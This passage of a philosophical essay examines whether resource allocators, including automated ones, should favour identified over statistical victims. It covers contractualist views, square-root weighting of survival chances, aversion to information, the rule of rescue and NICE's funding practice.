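*Ex post* contractualists, who originally included Scanlon, compare the complaints people will have once the outcomes are known. They give a death full weight even if it was unlikely to happen to that particular person. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly kill a child, whose complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. The ex post view therefore favours vaccine 1 over both of the others, much as the full-information principle does.

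In the mining case, Gareth and anyone who dies in a later accident have equally strong complaints. If two miners would die, the larger number breaks the tie and the mine should choose prevention. Rüger thinks this is too quick, because an average of two deaths doesn't mean there will be two. The chance of exactly two is about 27 per cent, and of at least two about 60 per cent. An ex post contractualist can take those odds into account, so it isn't obvious that the view favours prevention over saving Gareth.

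Taken strictly, the ex post view would forbid many activities, such as aviation and bridge-building, because they are sure to kill somebody eventually and most people who benefit gain much less than a life. The verdict can also depend on who makes the decision. In a case from Steuwer, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless the authorities add a chemical that carries an independent one-in-40-million risk of death for each person. Across 40 million people, the chance that somebody dies is about 63 per cent, which may be enough to forbid the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, it is just over 1 per cent, which may not be. It would then be wrong for the state to add the chemical but permissible for each county to do so, although every resident faces the same risk either way. A national allocator and a set of city allocators with identical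 rules would have the same problem.

But the ex post view has an advantage once the harm has happened. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why society should compensate the victims of risks that it was right to take.

Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view but make it less strict. On this account, people can complain about the risks they faced as well as what finally happened to them. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you were lucky but still have a complaint. In the vaccination case, a child who dies from vaccine 2 can complain of death and of having faced a 0.1 per cent risk of it. Under vaccine 1, every child can complain of a paralysed leg and of having faced certain paralysis. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, choosing vaccine 2 is justified.

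In the miners' case, Suikkanen adds that people rely on each other's assurances of help in an emergency. Gareth can complain both that he will die and that others have abandoned him, and the second complaint makes his case stronger when two other lives are at stake. But a principle of rescuing people even at the cost of 20,000 lives would make everyone's life much more dangerous, so the other miners' complaints would then be stronger. *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (2015) also appeals to social bonds, but argues that solidarity supports rescue better than contractualism does.

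The theory reproduces the verdicts many people want, but partly because it is so adjustable. Suikkanen acknowledges that some version of it will fit whatever the right answers turn out to be, depending on how much weight risk-based complaints get. The theory also seems to count paralysis that is certain to happen twice against vaccine 1, as a harm and as a risk.

### The doomed and the luckless

Steuwer returns to the ex ante view but drops Frick's concern with what the decision-maker knows. Suppose the government must divert a deadly hazard. If it diverts the hazard one way, Bob Johnson of Florida will lose a leg. If it diverts it the other way, dust will spread over California and kill the one resident who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, so on the evidence each of 40 million Californians has a tiny risk. But the person with the predisposition already exists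 and is certain to die if the dust spreads. Steuwer counts that person's complaint in full, so the government must choose the option in which Bob loses his leg.

In a second case, a giant roulette wheel replaces the dust and picks one Californian to die purely by chance. Before the spin, nobody is certain to die. Each resident can object only to a one-in-40-million risk of death, so Bob should keep his leg. Steuwer calls the victim of the dust *doomed* and the victim of the wheel *luckless*. The luckless victim had a real chance of escaping and could not have demanded a stranger's leg to avoid so small a risk.

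This settles Rüger's case of the lost list, because the 1,000 children are doomed whether or not anyone can read their names. It also means that being identified gives a person no advantage in itself. A trapped miner and an unknown carrier of a fatal gene have the same complaint if each will certainly die without help.

The drawback is that verdicts depend on where the risk comes from. A vaccine that kills through random mutation may be acceptable even if one that kills as many people through a hidden gene is not. Steuwer accepts this. Rüger doubts that purely objective chances exist, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it needs them. The distinction would also be hard to program. If a model gives 100 patients a 2 per cent risk of death each, that could mean that two of them already have an undetected fatal disease, or that all 100 are exposed to the same random danger.

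Steuwer also raises a problem for ex post contractualism. In three imagined cases, each of 40 million people faces a one-in-40-million risk of death. In the first, a wheel kills exactly one of them. In the second, independently firing guns have a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one. In the third, a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing them all and otherwise does nothing. The expected number of deaths is one in each case. But if ex post contractualists discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that anyone is harmed, the complaint is overwhelming against the wheel and trivial against the gas. To treat the three cases alike, they would have to add up millions of trivial complaints, which they refuse to do for the football viewers.

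### People who may not exist

Zameska accepts that ex post contractualists cannot treat all equal expected losses alike, but gives a different reason for this. Contractualism is about justifying our conduct to actual people. When we deliberate, we represent them by *standpoints*, such as "the patient" or "the person in the box". A standpoint is *definite* if we know that at least one real person occupies it and *indefinite* if it may be empty.

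In the earlier choice between firing the revolver at someone and destroying the box that may be empty, each option has a one-in-six chance of killing a person. If the box is occupied, two people have equal complaints, so you can justify either choice. If it is empty, destroying it wrongs nobody, while firing the revolver endangers a real person without protecting anyone. You can therefore justify destroying the box whether or not it is occupied, but firing the revolver only if it is. Zameska concludes that definite standpoints take priority when the possible harms are equal.

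One might object that contractualists assess general rules, and that always flipping a coin would kill as many people in the long run as always destroying the box. Zameska replies that a rule is only as good as the acts it permits. If you flipped the coin, you would fire the revolver while the box was empty in five cases out of twelve.

The view faces a harder case when there is a one-in-six chance that the box contains 100 people. Giving priority to the definite person seems to require destroying the box, with nearly 17 expected deaths, to spare one person a one-in-six risk. Zameska attributes this result to the fact that contractualism does not allow complaints to be added up, and grants that some readers will see it as a reason to reject contractualism itself.

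Zameska presents the argument as a limited defence of favouring identified victims, because we know that they exist, while statistical victims may turn out to be nobody. But the argument covers fewer cases than this suggests. The 100 miners on a payroll all exist, and only their fates are uncertain, as with the person facing the revolver. "The miner who will die without the safety measure" may describe nobody, but so may "the person whom the revolver kills", and Zameska still counts the revolver's target as definite. The argument works best where the beneficiaries themselves may never exist, as with the hospital bed kept free for an emergency.

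### One budget under each version

In the earlier choice between saving one named patient and cutting the risk of death by 0.0002 for each of 10,000 current residents, prevention saves two lives on average. If the residents' risks are independent, prevention has about a 59 per cent chance of saving at least two people.

| Version | What the allocator should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (Frick) | Treat the patient | The patient's complaint is 5,000 times as strong as any resident's |
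| Ex post, with numbers as tie-breaker | Probably choose prevention | It is more likely than not that at least two residents would die, each with a complaint equal to the patient's |
| Ex post, with complaints about risk (Suikkanen) | Treat the patient | The patient dies and also loses the assurance of help, while the added risk to others is small |
| Objective ex ante (Steuwer) | Treat the patient if the residents' deaths are a matter of chance; choose prevention if two of them already have a fatal hidden condition | Two doomed residents outnumber one doomed patient |
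| Ex post, with priority for definite people (Zameska) | Decide as on the ordinary ex post view, because all the residents exist | The patient would gain priority if the others were people who might never exist |

Three of the five versions can lead an allocator to treat the patient, so a single choice like this would not show which one it follows. The differences appear when the case changes. If prevention covered 100 million people and saved 20,000 lives on average, Suikkanen's allocator would switch to prevention, while Frick's would do so only by overriding the contractualist verdict. Frick's allocator would switch if a blood test showed that two particular residents would die without the measure. Steuwer's would choose prevention even before the test, provided it knew that two residents had the condition.

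## Fair chances, concentrated risk and better prediction

Frick's contractualist puts the trapped miner first by refusing to add up the smaller complaints of the hundred others. Stefánsson also puts the miner first, but does add up what everyone stands to gain. On this account, survival chances have *decreasing marginal moral value*, meaning that raising someone's chance of survival by a given amount does more moral good if the chance was low to begin with. Similarly, a first pair of shoes is worth a lot to a barefoot person, and an eleventh pair is worth very little.

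The account starts with two patients who have equally strong claims to a hospital's only kidney and will die without a transplant. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, even though one patient will live and one will die whatever it does. Stefánsson explains this by saying that going from no chance to a half chance matters more than going from a half chance to certainty. Giving both patients a half chance is then worth more than giving one certainty and the other no chance.

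The same reasoning applies to the mine. A rescue raises the trapped miner's chance of survival from zero to near certainty, which includes the first few percentage points, the ones that matter most. The safety measures add one percentage point to each of the other miners' chances, which are already good.

### Putting numbers on a chance

Any function that rises more and more slowly would express this idea. Stefánsson uses the square root because it is simple, so the exact figures are only illustrative:

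moral value = sum over people of √(chance of survival).

If the hospital gives the kidney directly to one patient, the total is √1 + √0 = 1. If it tosses a coin, the total is √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41.

Rescuing the miner is worth √1 − √0 = 1. Suppose each of the 100 other miners has a 0.90 chance of survival, which the safety measures would raise to 0.91. Each improvement is worth √0.91 − √0.90, or about 0.0053, so all 100 are worth 0.53. Both options save one life on average, but the rescue is worth nearly twice as much. The safety measures are worth more than the rescue only if they cover at least 191 miners, when they save 1.91 lives on average. An observer would conclude that this allocator has a *w* of about 1.9.

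The break-even point depends on how safe the other miners already are.

| Other miners' chance of survival without the measures | Value of one extra point for 100 of them | Miners needed to outweigh the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 191 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 143 |
| 0.20 | 1.10 | 91 |

For small improvements, one rescue is worth about 2√*p* expected lives among people whose chance of survival is *p*. The apparent weight therefore never exceeds 2 with the square root, though a more sharply curved function would allow a higher weight.

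### Four conditions

Stefánsson thinks that any good argument for favouring identified people has to meet four conditions, and that earlier arguments each miss at least one.

A theory that favours people at concentrated risk must still let large enough benefits to others outweigh their claims. If, instead of rescuing the miner, we could take safety measures that raised the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 for each of ten million others, taking the square root of each person's chance would make those measures worth more than 540,000 rescues. Frick needs a separate principle to reach that verdict. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) makes the same point with a case in which we can either save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die, or stop a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. Francis grants that the certainty of Ted's death may count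 for something, but not enough to outweigh 800 lives. Square-root weighting values stopping the lottery at 400 and saving Ted at 1.

A good argument must also do more than break ties. Norman Daniels thought that concentrated risk could decide only between options that save the same number of lives. He would therefore have to abandon the miner if the safety measures raised each of the 100 others' chance of survival by 1.0001 percentage points instead of one, whereas the miner would still come first with the square root.

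The priority should be weaker where everybody is in danger. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal asked whether poorer countries should pay for dialysis before they can afford to treat most of the people who need blood-pressure drugs, which prevent kidney failure. The table shows that, on this account, it takes fewer of the other miners to outweigh the rescue as their chances get worse. In the last row, safety measures for 100 miners are worth more than the rescue, although both save one life on average. The case for the trapped miner therefore depends on the others being reasonably safe, as Stefánsson assumes. With the square root, they need a chance of survival above about 25 per cent.

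The remaining condition is Dan Brock's principle that all human lives have equal moral worth. The philosopher Michael Slote defends favouring identified people by arguing that empathy responds more to definite, present people. But we also empathise more with those we love, and some people attract nobody's empathy. On Stefánsson's account, raising a person's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 counts the same whoever they are.

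### Risk without a name

The formula uses only people's chances, so it can favour people whom nobody can identify. In the case of Alice and her four friends, saving Alice is worth 1, while raising each friend's chance from 0.75 to 1 is worth only 0.54 in total, so Alice comes first.

Żuradzki changes the case so that all five people will die without help. A rescuer can either save Anthony for certain or save one of his four friends, without knowing in advance which one. Saving Anthony is again worth 1. Helping the friends raises each one's chance from 0 to 0.25, which is worth 4 × √0.25 = 2, so an allocator using the formula would help them and let Anthony, the one identified beneficiary, die.

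Żuradzki uses Anthony's case against an older argument about fairness. Daniels held that "concentration of risk matters morally", and John Broome and Ben Saunders treat chances as goods that we should share out fairly. In Saunders's words, "the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit". This argument was meant to protect identified people, but in Anthony's case sharing out chances fairly means helping the four friends. The objection works against anyone who favours identified people as such. It is weaker against Stefánsson, who follows Cohen and colleagues in defining the favoured people as those at high risk, because all five people in Anthony's case are at high risk.

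Under Caspar Hare's rules, by contrast, the rescuer should save Anthony if it is purely chance which friend would live. Saving him does one person a great deal of good and deprives each friend of only a one-in-four chance of survival. The two theories therefore agree about Alice but disagree about Anthony, so a designer could use both cases to test which theory an allocator follows.

Hare also doubts that chances are goods at all. He argues that someone who dies is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living. Stefánsson thinks that a chance can be good for a person even if the hoped-for outcome doesn't happen. The defence of lotteries and rescue does not depend on that claim, but would be less attractive without it.

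Thinking of people by name can even mislead. Steuwer imagines a doctor with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease *x* and the other disease *y*, but the doctor does not know which has which and must give both the same treatment. If the doctor thinks of them by name, each has an even chance of either disease, so their interests look identical. If the doctor thinks of them as "the patient with *x*" and "the patient with *y*", the doctor can see that helping one means harming the other. Steuwer prefers the second description because it contains what matters about each patient's situation.

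To show that people object to concentrated risk, Steuwer cites a since-debunked story about the bombing of Coventry in the Second World War. Churchill supposedly knew that the attack was coming and let it happen to protect military intelligence and lower the overall death toll. Many people saw this as a serious accusation. Steuwer thinks they were reacting to the difference between dooming people in one city and exposing people elsewhere to bad luck. That explanation is plausible, but people may also have objected to a leader abandoning citizens he could have warned.

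### Paying to move danger around

Nir Eyal, who defends the reasoning that the story attributes to Churchill, devised a wartime case that is awkward for Stefánsson. During an air raid, a power station worker notices a streetlamp left on, which makes a nearby house a likely target. Turning it off would be expensive and would not reduce the expected number of deaths, because the city has no empty lots and the bombs would fall on another house.

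On Stefánsson's account, the worker has a reason to pay, because turning off the lamp replaces a large danger to one household with a small danger to many. Stefánsson suggests that this seems wrong partly because the worker would then contribute to the deaths of whoever the bombs hit. But he concedes that some readers will still find the result counterintuitive, and accepts this as a drawback of the view. The equivalent for a hospital would be to spend part of its budget redistributing risks among its patients without reducing the expected number of deaths.

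Equalising chances also seems to require tossing the coin again and again, because each toss leaves one kidney patient with no chance. Stefánsson answers that the first toss has already settled the two patients' competing claims, and losing it does not create a new one. A mine collapse does create a new claim, even if the miners drew lots for who would work that shift. If a third patient with an equal claim arrives before the operation, the hospital should hold a weighted draw, giving the newcomer a one-in-three chance and the winner of the toss two in three. All three patients will then have had the same overall chance.

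More trouble arises when the groups differ in size. Suppose four people are in one sinking lifeboat and one person is in another, and there is time to reach only one boat. With the square root, the best option is a lottery that gives the four a 94 per cent chance, which has a value of 4.12, compared with 4 for simply saving them. If the larger boat holds 99 people, the best lottery still has a one in 10,000 chance of saving the one person instead of the 99.

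To reduce such risks, Stefánsson suggests that the value of an extra percentage point may start to increase as a person gets close to certain survival. Raising a person's chance of survival from 0.99 to 1 could then matter more than raising it from 0.59 to 0.60. Many people seem to value their own chances this way. But the proposal would favour the safer person in a choice between those two improvements, and too large an increase would undermine the case for tossing a coin for the kidney.

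The concession may be more damaging than that. In a rich country, most working-age adults have a better than 99 per cent chance of surviving the year, so many safety measures operate in the range where value may be increasing. If the 100 miners are in that range, the safety measures might be worth more than the rescue. The answer also depends on the period over which survival is measured, which the account doesn't specify. A miner with a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving each year has only about a 92 per cent chance of surviving forty years.

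The square root overvalues tiny chances. Suppose an allocator can either save one doomed person for certain or give each of a million doomed people a one-in-a-million chance. Both options save one life on average. But the square roots of the million chances add up to 1,000, compared with 1 for the certain rescue, even though there is a 37 per cent chance that everyone in the larger group dies. Stefánsson replies that any theory that adds up small benefits has similar results, and that anyone who finds them unacceptable could limit the adding. Without such limits, a hospital with many dying patients would have a reason to spread its budget across treatments that almost never work.

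### When a model finds the patient

Suppose that 100 patients each have a 1 per cent risk of dying this month, as far as the hospital can tell, and that exactly one of them will die. Treating all 100 would remove the danger. If each patient's chance of survival is valued at its square root, the treatment is worth 100 × (1 − √0.99), or about 0.50.

The hospital then runs a new predictive model, which correctly identifies the patient who will die without treatment. That patient's chance of surviving untreated is now 0 and everyone else's is 1, so preventing the death is worth 1. The treatment saves the same person as before, yet its value has doubled only because the allocator's knowledge has changed. An allocator that adds up statistical shares gets a total of 1 both before and after the prediction.

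Real models are less precise, and the effect is smaller. In the earlier example, a model sorted 1,000 patients with ten expected deaths into 20 patients at 40 per cent risk and 980 at about 0.2 per cent. Preventing all ten deaths is worth 5.01 before the sorting and 5.51 afterwards. It would be worth 10 if the model could identify every victim.

Prediction has this effect because it makes the untreated situation look worse. Before the model runs, the 100 patients' chances are worth 100 × √0.99, or 99.50. Afterwards they are worth 99. An allocator that measures value by its current probabilities would count the prediction itself as a loss of 0.50 and would show *aversion to information*, giving up something to avoid the prediction.

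The aversion is most serious when the information is useful. Suppose the hospital has only one bed and the treatment saves a dying patient one time in five. The expected number of survivors is 99.002 if the hospital assigns the bed at random, and 99.2 if it uses the model to give the bed to the patient who needs it. But the square root gives 99.50 without the model and 99 + √0.2, or 99.45, with it. The allocator would therefore leave the model switched off, and about 0.2 fewer patients would be expected to survive each time.

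This result assumes that the allocator uses the probabilities it will have after the prediction. If it instead judged the whole plan by the probabilities it has now, the hospital would run the model, because each patient would have a 99.2 per cent chance with it and about 99.0 per cent without it. But to keep using those figures after the model has identified the dying patient, the staff would have to treat that patient as still having a 99 per cent chance, which means giving up the priority for concentrated risk that led to the aversion to information.

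Stefánsson's own cases also depend on which moment counts. After the coin has landed, one kidney patient has a chance of 1 and the other has 0, just as if the hospital had chosen one of them directly. The lottery is better only if we consider the chances before the toss, whereas the trapped miner comes first only if we consider them after the collapse. This difference is meant to be explained by the idea that a collapse creates a new claim and a coin toss does not. It is less clear what to say about a model's prediction, which doesn't put anyone in danger and so resembles neither event.

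### Chances in the world and chances on the evidence

*Evidential* probabilities depend on someone's evidence, while *objective* probabilities depend on how the world is, whether or not anyone knows it. Stefánsson chooses objective ones, partly to avoid the aversion to information and partly because a chance should be something that can be good for the person who has it. If new evidence suggests that a woman called Daphne is more likely to survive than her doctors thought, she will welcome the news, but her situation was already that good before the evidence arrived.

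Stefánsson adopts a theory of objective chance by the philosophers Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer because it allows chances between 0 and 1 even if the laws of nature settle everything in advance. In this theory, the chances are the numbers in whichever set of rules best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what actually happens. A rule that gives each side of a symmetrical coin a chance of one half probably belongs in that set, even if physics determines how every toss will land.

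Suppose a million children would all survive without a vaccine. One vaccine will kill a particular child, who is known to have a rare gene, while another will kill one child on average, at random. If we add up the square roots of the children's chances of survival, the total falls by 1 with the first vaccine and by about 0.50 with the second, so by this measure it is worth paying extra for the second.

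Suppose doctors choose the second vaccine and an oracle then offers to tell them which child will die. Someone who cares about evidential probabilities would pay the oracle to keep quiet. Someone who cares about objective probabilities has much less reason to, because every child really did have the same small risk. The news might even help, since the doctors could try to make the rest of that child's life as good as possible. Stefánsson admits that the objective view has an awkward consequence, since it still favors the second vaccine even if the oracle names the child who will die before anyone decides.

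On the objective view, the value of preventing the one death among the hospital's 100 patients depends on its cause. If one patient has a hidden tumour that makes death certain without treatment, that patient's chance of survival was 0 all along, and preventing the death was worth 1 before anyone ran the model. If the danger is a random event, such as an infection that any of them might catch, each patient really has a 99 per cent chance of survival, preventing the death is worth 0.50, and no model could have found the victim in advance.

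The hospital will often not know which explanation is true. If it thinks they are equally likely, it can use the average, 0.75. Further tests might move that figure up to 1 or down to 0.50, but would not change it on average, so the hospital has no reason to avoid testing. Steuwer's distinction between doomed and luckless victims depends on the same facts, and Steuwer thinks we often have at least some evidence about which kind of case we are in.

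Even objective chances depend on when we assess them. Zameska points out that before someone spins the cylinder of a revolver loaded with one round, there is a one-in-six chance that the round will stop in the firing position. Once the cylinder stops, the round's position is settled, even if nobody knows it. Similarly, a tumour that began with a random mutation was a matter of chance last year but is a fact now. It is natural for an allocator to use the chances at the time of its decision, because it can still help then.

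### Should priority depend on how good the model is?

An allocator that relies on evidential probabilities must also choose which evidence to use. The same patient might have a 2 per cent risk when described as a 60-year-old woman and a 9 per cent risk when described as a smoker who has recently been in hospital. Mahtani pointed out this dependence on description. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* adds that almost every choice of policy allows many rival ways of designating the same people. When engineers choose the variables for a model, they choose among such descriptions. Two models can both be accurate on average and still give the same patient very different scores.

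Every allocator depends on the model to some extent, since even one with *w* = 1 has to estimate who will benefit, but extra weight for concentrated risk increases that dependence. Suppose two patients will both die without a treatment that is certain to work. The model predicts a 90 per cent risk of death for one, who has a long medical record, and 10 per cent for the other, who rarely sees a doctor. Their statistical shares are 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of nine to one. With the square root, the values are 0.68 and 0.05, or about 13 to one. The second patient was already at a disadvantage because the model has less data on them, and the formula increases that disadvantage.

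A defender of the evidential view may reply that an allocator can act only on its evidence. That is true, but the evidence can include what is known about causes. Suppose the hospital has good reason to think that a hidden disease has already settled whether each patient will live. Every objective chance is then 0 or 1. Since √0 = 0 and √1 = 1, taking the square root changes nothing, so the expected value of treating each patient is their statistical share, and the ratio between the two patients returns to nine to one.

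On the objective view, the square root makes a difference only if somebody's survival is still a matter of chance, and a risk score cannot show whether it is. For ten patients who each score 10 per cent, treating them all is worth 1 if one of them already has a fatal disease and about 0.51 if they all face the same random danger.

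## The rule of rescue and the duties of different roles

Most people who would rescue the trapped miner would do so because they feel they can't leave a man to die when they could reach him, not because they have worked out anybody's chances. In 1986 the American medical ethicist Albert Jonsen named this feeling the *rule of rescue*. Jonsen had worked on assessments of new medical technologies, and had noticed that decision-makers relied on cost-effectiveness to decide whether to fund treatments that improved lives, but not whether to fund treatments that saved them. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* (Charlton, 2021) retells one of his examples, an artificial heart that might give some 25,000 people a year four more years of life, to the detriment of the "invisible multitudes" who die of other conditions. Jonsen thought the impulse to rescue had great moral significance but feared that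 it was becoming a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

Five years later, David Hadorn used the idea to explain public anger in Oregon. The state had ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It had to reorder the list because people wanted potentially life-saving treatments, such as appendectomies, ranked above more cost-effective ones, such as capping teeth. März, Holm and Schlander (2021), in *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, credit Hadorn with making identification part of the rule. In his version, people cannot stand idly by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened and effective help exists.

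Later definitions vary, but Charlton finds three conditions in most of them. The help must bring large benefits to people at risk of death or serious harm, those people must be identifiable, and the rescuer must be willing to forgo significant benefits to others. An allocator that follows the rule in this sense has a *w* above 1 for people in grave danger, such as 1.5 or 50. On a stricter definition, cost doesn't matter and *w* is infinite.

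Many definitions of the rule of rescue also require the danger to be imminent. Weyma Lübbe argues that a rescue is urgent when it is the last chance to help, however far off the death may be. A patient whose skin cancer has not yet spread may be years from dying but need surgery now. März and colleagues use this argument to count Covid vaccination as a rescue for people over 85, more than a quarter of whom would die if they caught the virus. This stretches the rule a long way, because doctors knew which people were at risk but not which of them would have died without the vaccine.

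### Respect, reassurance and empathy

One defence of the rule is that refusing a rescue expresses disrespect. A community that lets a miner die because the rescue is too expensive seems to treat him as not worth the money, while a cut to the safety budget doesn't seem to insult anyone in particular. But this difference depends on what people can see. The widow of a miner who dies in a preventable accident could also complain that the company put a price on his life, and he deserved as much respect before his accident as Gareth did after his.

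In *The rule of rescue*, McKie and Richardson (2003) offer the utilitarian defence that rescues reassure everyone that they live in a community that values life. The total benefit could be large because so many people share it. Suppose a rescue costs £1 million and gains 10 years of healthy life, while the same money would gain 40 years elsewhere. In a country of 60 million, the reassurance would make up the difference if each person valued it as much as about 16 seconds of healthy life. If the country carried out 10,000 such rescues a year, however, the reassurance would have to be worth nearly two days of healthy life per person every year. The defence is therefore more convincing for a rare mine disaster than for the routine decisions of a health service. People might also feel less reassured if they knew that the policy lowered their own chance of survival.

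McKie and Richardson suggest measuring the effect in two stages. Researchers would first estimate how much a treatment benefits the patient, then use a *person trade-off*, which asks how many people helped in one way would be as good as a given number helped in another. Comparing identified patients with statistical ones in this way would come close to measuring *w*. But McKie and Richardson also give the main objection to using it, which is that fairness forbids discriminating between people on morally irrelevant grounds, and being identifiable does not seem relevant.

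Michael Slote's defence of favouring identified people rests on empathy, so he would deny that it is irrelevant. He holds that an act is wrong if it shows a lack of fully developed empathy. Moore (1996), in *Caring for Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, gives a less flattering account of why people feel more for those they can identify. Our ancestors spread their genes by helping familiar people, who were often relatives, and a face on television can now trigger the same response. Helpers may also unconsciously expect something in return. The parents of a premature baby know who saved it, but a pregnant woman who gets extra food usually can't tell whether it helped, since most babies at risk of premature birth are born at term anyway.

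An evolutionary explanation doesn't show that a feeling is mistaken, and Moore doesn't claim that it does. But one of Moore's examples shows how badly people can distribute help when they are guided by sympathy. In the early 1960s, an anonymous committee of middle-class city dwellers in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get dialysis. They favoured men, married people, and wealthier and better-educated patients. Slote can answer that fully developed empathy would not be so narrow. But if people ought to correct their empathy when it leads them to neglect strangers unlike themselves, they may also have to correct it for strangers they cannot see.

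### How NICE treats the rule

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. It compares them by their cost per *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which is equivalent to one year in perfect health or two years at half that quality. NICE's *Our principles* says the institute "cannot apply the 'rule of rescue'", which it defines as the desire to help an identifiable person in mortal danger whatever the cost. Its reason is that the needs of the whole population come first, including those of people who are "not known and not represented".

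NICE had consulted its Citizens Council, whose members it chose to be broadly representative of British adults, about the rule of rescue. In the council's *Rule of rescue* (2006), 21 of 27 members opposed rejecting the rule completely. They wanted limited exceptions based on factors such as the patient's chance of a longer life and the available alternatives. NICE overruled them two years later, as The Independent reported in *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*. Peter Littlejohns, NICE's clinical and public health director, said that a formal rule was unnecessary because the general guidance already allowed for exceptional cases.

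The largest exception today is for very rare diseases. NICE's standard limit is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, but it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 for drugs in its programme for these diseases. Charlton found that by 2021 NICE had assessed 13 drugs under the programme and recommended all of them, including a treatment likely to go to one patient a year. The health service can probably produce a QALY elsewhere for £5,000 to £15,000, so Charlton estimates that each QALY gained at these prices takes between 6 and 60 QALYs from other patients. NICE also invites patients and carers to describe their experiences, and when a disease affects only a few dozen people, its committees meet a large share of them. Charlton concludes that NICE acts in accordance with the rule of rescue, though probably not because of it, and suggests that it may have succumbed to the identifiable victim effect.

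NICE has since given a fuller explanation in *Highly specialised technologies* (2025). It accepts an "inevitable reduction in overall health gain" to encourage research on very rare diseases and give patients fairer access to treatment. Neither reason depends on knowing who the patients are. The entry criteria also fit poorly with a preference for identified people. A drug qualifies only if no more than 300 people in England are eligible for it, but NICE excludes medicines made for one person's unique genetic profile, even though no patient is easier to identify. At least on paper, the programme therefore seems to prioritise rarity and severity more than identification. NICE's reasons still don't explain why the cost-effectiveness limit should be up to ten times higher than usual rather than, say, twice as high.

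Several priorities can also add up to a combined weight that nobody chose. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* describes how overlapping rules could set a cost limit of £300,000 per QALY or more for a drug that treats young adults with a very rare disease, while a drug for slightly older adults with a similarly serious but more common disease could face a limit ten to fifteen times lower.

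### What a doctor owes and what a planner owes

The British Medical Association criticised NICE's decision in 2008, arguing that doctors must do their best for their patients. *Expensive care?*, on the ethics of intensive care, similarly describes the rule of rescue as a special obligation to save the identifiable patients in one's own care. On this view, a doctor may sometimes give a treatment that guidelines for the whole population would reject as too expensive.

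NICE doesn't have patients the way a doctor does. Richard Cookson, Christopher McCabe and Aki Tsuchiya accept that a humane health system should allow exceptions in clinical decisions about identified individuals. But they deny that the impulse to rescue carries over to national policy, where policymakers choose between groups of people they cannot identify.

Lübbe replies that planners determine what doctors can do. If a ministry refuses to pay for artificial hearts, no surgeon can obey the rule of rescue by implanting one. Mark Sheehan thinks policymakers may have both an impartial duty to the public and a special duty to critically ill patients, and must weigh them against each other. Lübbe is right that the ministry's choice can prevent a rescue, but it can equally prevent a vaccination, so this power doesn't show that the ministry owes more to the patient who needs the heart.

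The doctor's special duty also gives less support to favoring identified people than it seems to, because it depends on who is in her care, not on whether she can identify them. Suppose a doctor is responsible for 30 patients, one of whom will have a cardiac arrest tonight, though nobody knows which. She owes that patient a working defibrillator as much as she owes treatment to the patient in front of her. She doesn't owe the same to a patient on another doctor's ward, even if she knows his name.

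### Which role an automated allocator has

The city's software, which ranks 400 applicants for 50 flats, has the same relationship to all of them. Even if it had a special duty to each applicant, the 400 duties would be equal and would not justify favoring anyone. In this respect it is like a planner. The caseworker who has met the applicant in 62nd place is more like a doctor, although her employer also expects her to be fair to the applicant in 50th.

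A hospital's allocator is a harder case, because it may have to choose between current inpatients and people who might arrive tomorrow. The hospital has accepted responsibility for its inpatients and remains responsible when software assigns the beds, so it might program the allocator to give them extra weight. This would not be an identified-person weight, because every inpatient would get it, including the one whose cardiac arrest nobody can predict.

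Reassurance is the easiest of the three defences of the rule of rescue to apply to software, because it depends on what the public believes, not what the allocator feels. The argument from respect applies in part. A city expresses an attitude to its residents when it chooses a scoring rule, and an applicant may find a refusal from a machine more insulting than one from an official. That is a good reason to have an official explain the refusal, but a weaker reason to give the applicant a flat that would otherwise go to somebody else.

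The argument from empathy transfers least well to an AI allocator. Slote judges acts by the caring they show, and an allocator that computes scores doesn't care about anyone. Moore suggests that the feeling originates in protecting relatives and expecting favours, but an allocator has no relatives to protect and no favours to expect. Designers could give extra points to the people humans feel most for, but the software would then reproduce empathy's partiality without the caring that, for Slote, justifies it.

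### Speaking for one patient and ranking them all

Kate Spall persuaded her local health trust in Wales to pay for a kidney cancer drug for her mother and went on to campaign for other patients. An AI assistant could do similar work for any patient who asked, by finding the relevant criteria, collecting medical records and drafting an appeal. Like a lawyer, it could favour its client as long as it didn't invent symptoms or hide facts that the rules require it to disclose.

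Such partiality is acceptable because somebody else compares the client with everyone who wants the same thing. If an allocator took the side of whichever patient it was considering, nobody would make that comparison. A developer's published guidelines might require loyalty to users, which suits an assistant but not an allocator, even if the same model does both jobs.

The allocator also has to decide how to treat an assistant's appeal. An appeal should change a client's score if it reveals, for example, a hospital stay missing from the client's record, but not if it only retells facts the city already has more movingly. A city could enforce this by extracting from each appeal only the facts its scoring rule uses, but it would then miss anything important the rule's designers forgot to include. If only some applicants have assistants, the others may still lose places because nobody searched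 their records. The city could reduce that unfairness by offering everyone the same search.

### When reasonable people disagree

Daniels at first thought that the preference for identified victims had no moral force. After considering the arguments on both sides, he concluded that reasonable people can disagree about it. This creates a problem for governments, because any policy they adopt will go against the reasonable views of some citizens. Daniels and James Sabin had already proposed a procedure for such disputes, *accountability for reasonableness*. It requires decision-makers to publish their decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant, allow appeals and revisions, and make sure these conditions are met. On this approach, the public should settle an allocator's *w* through a fair process rather than leave it to engineers or philosophers.

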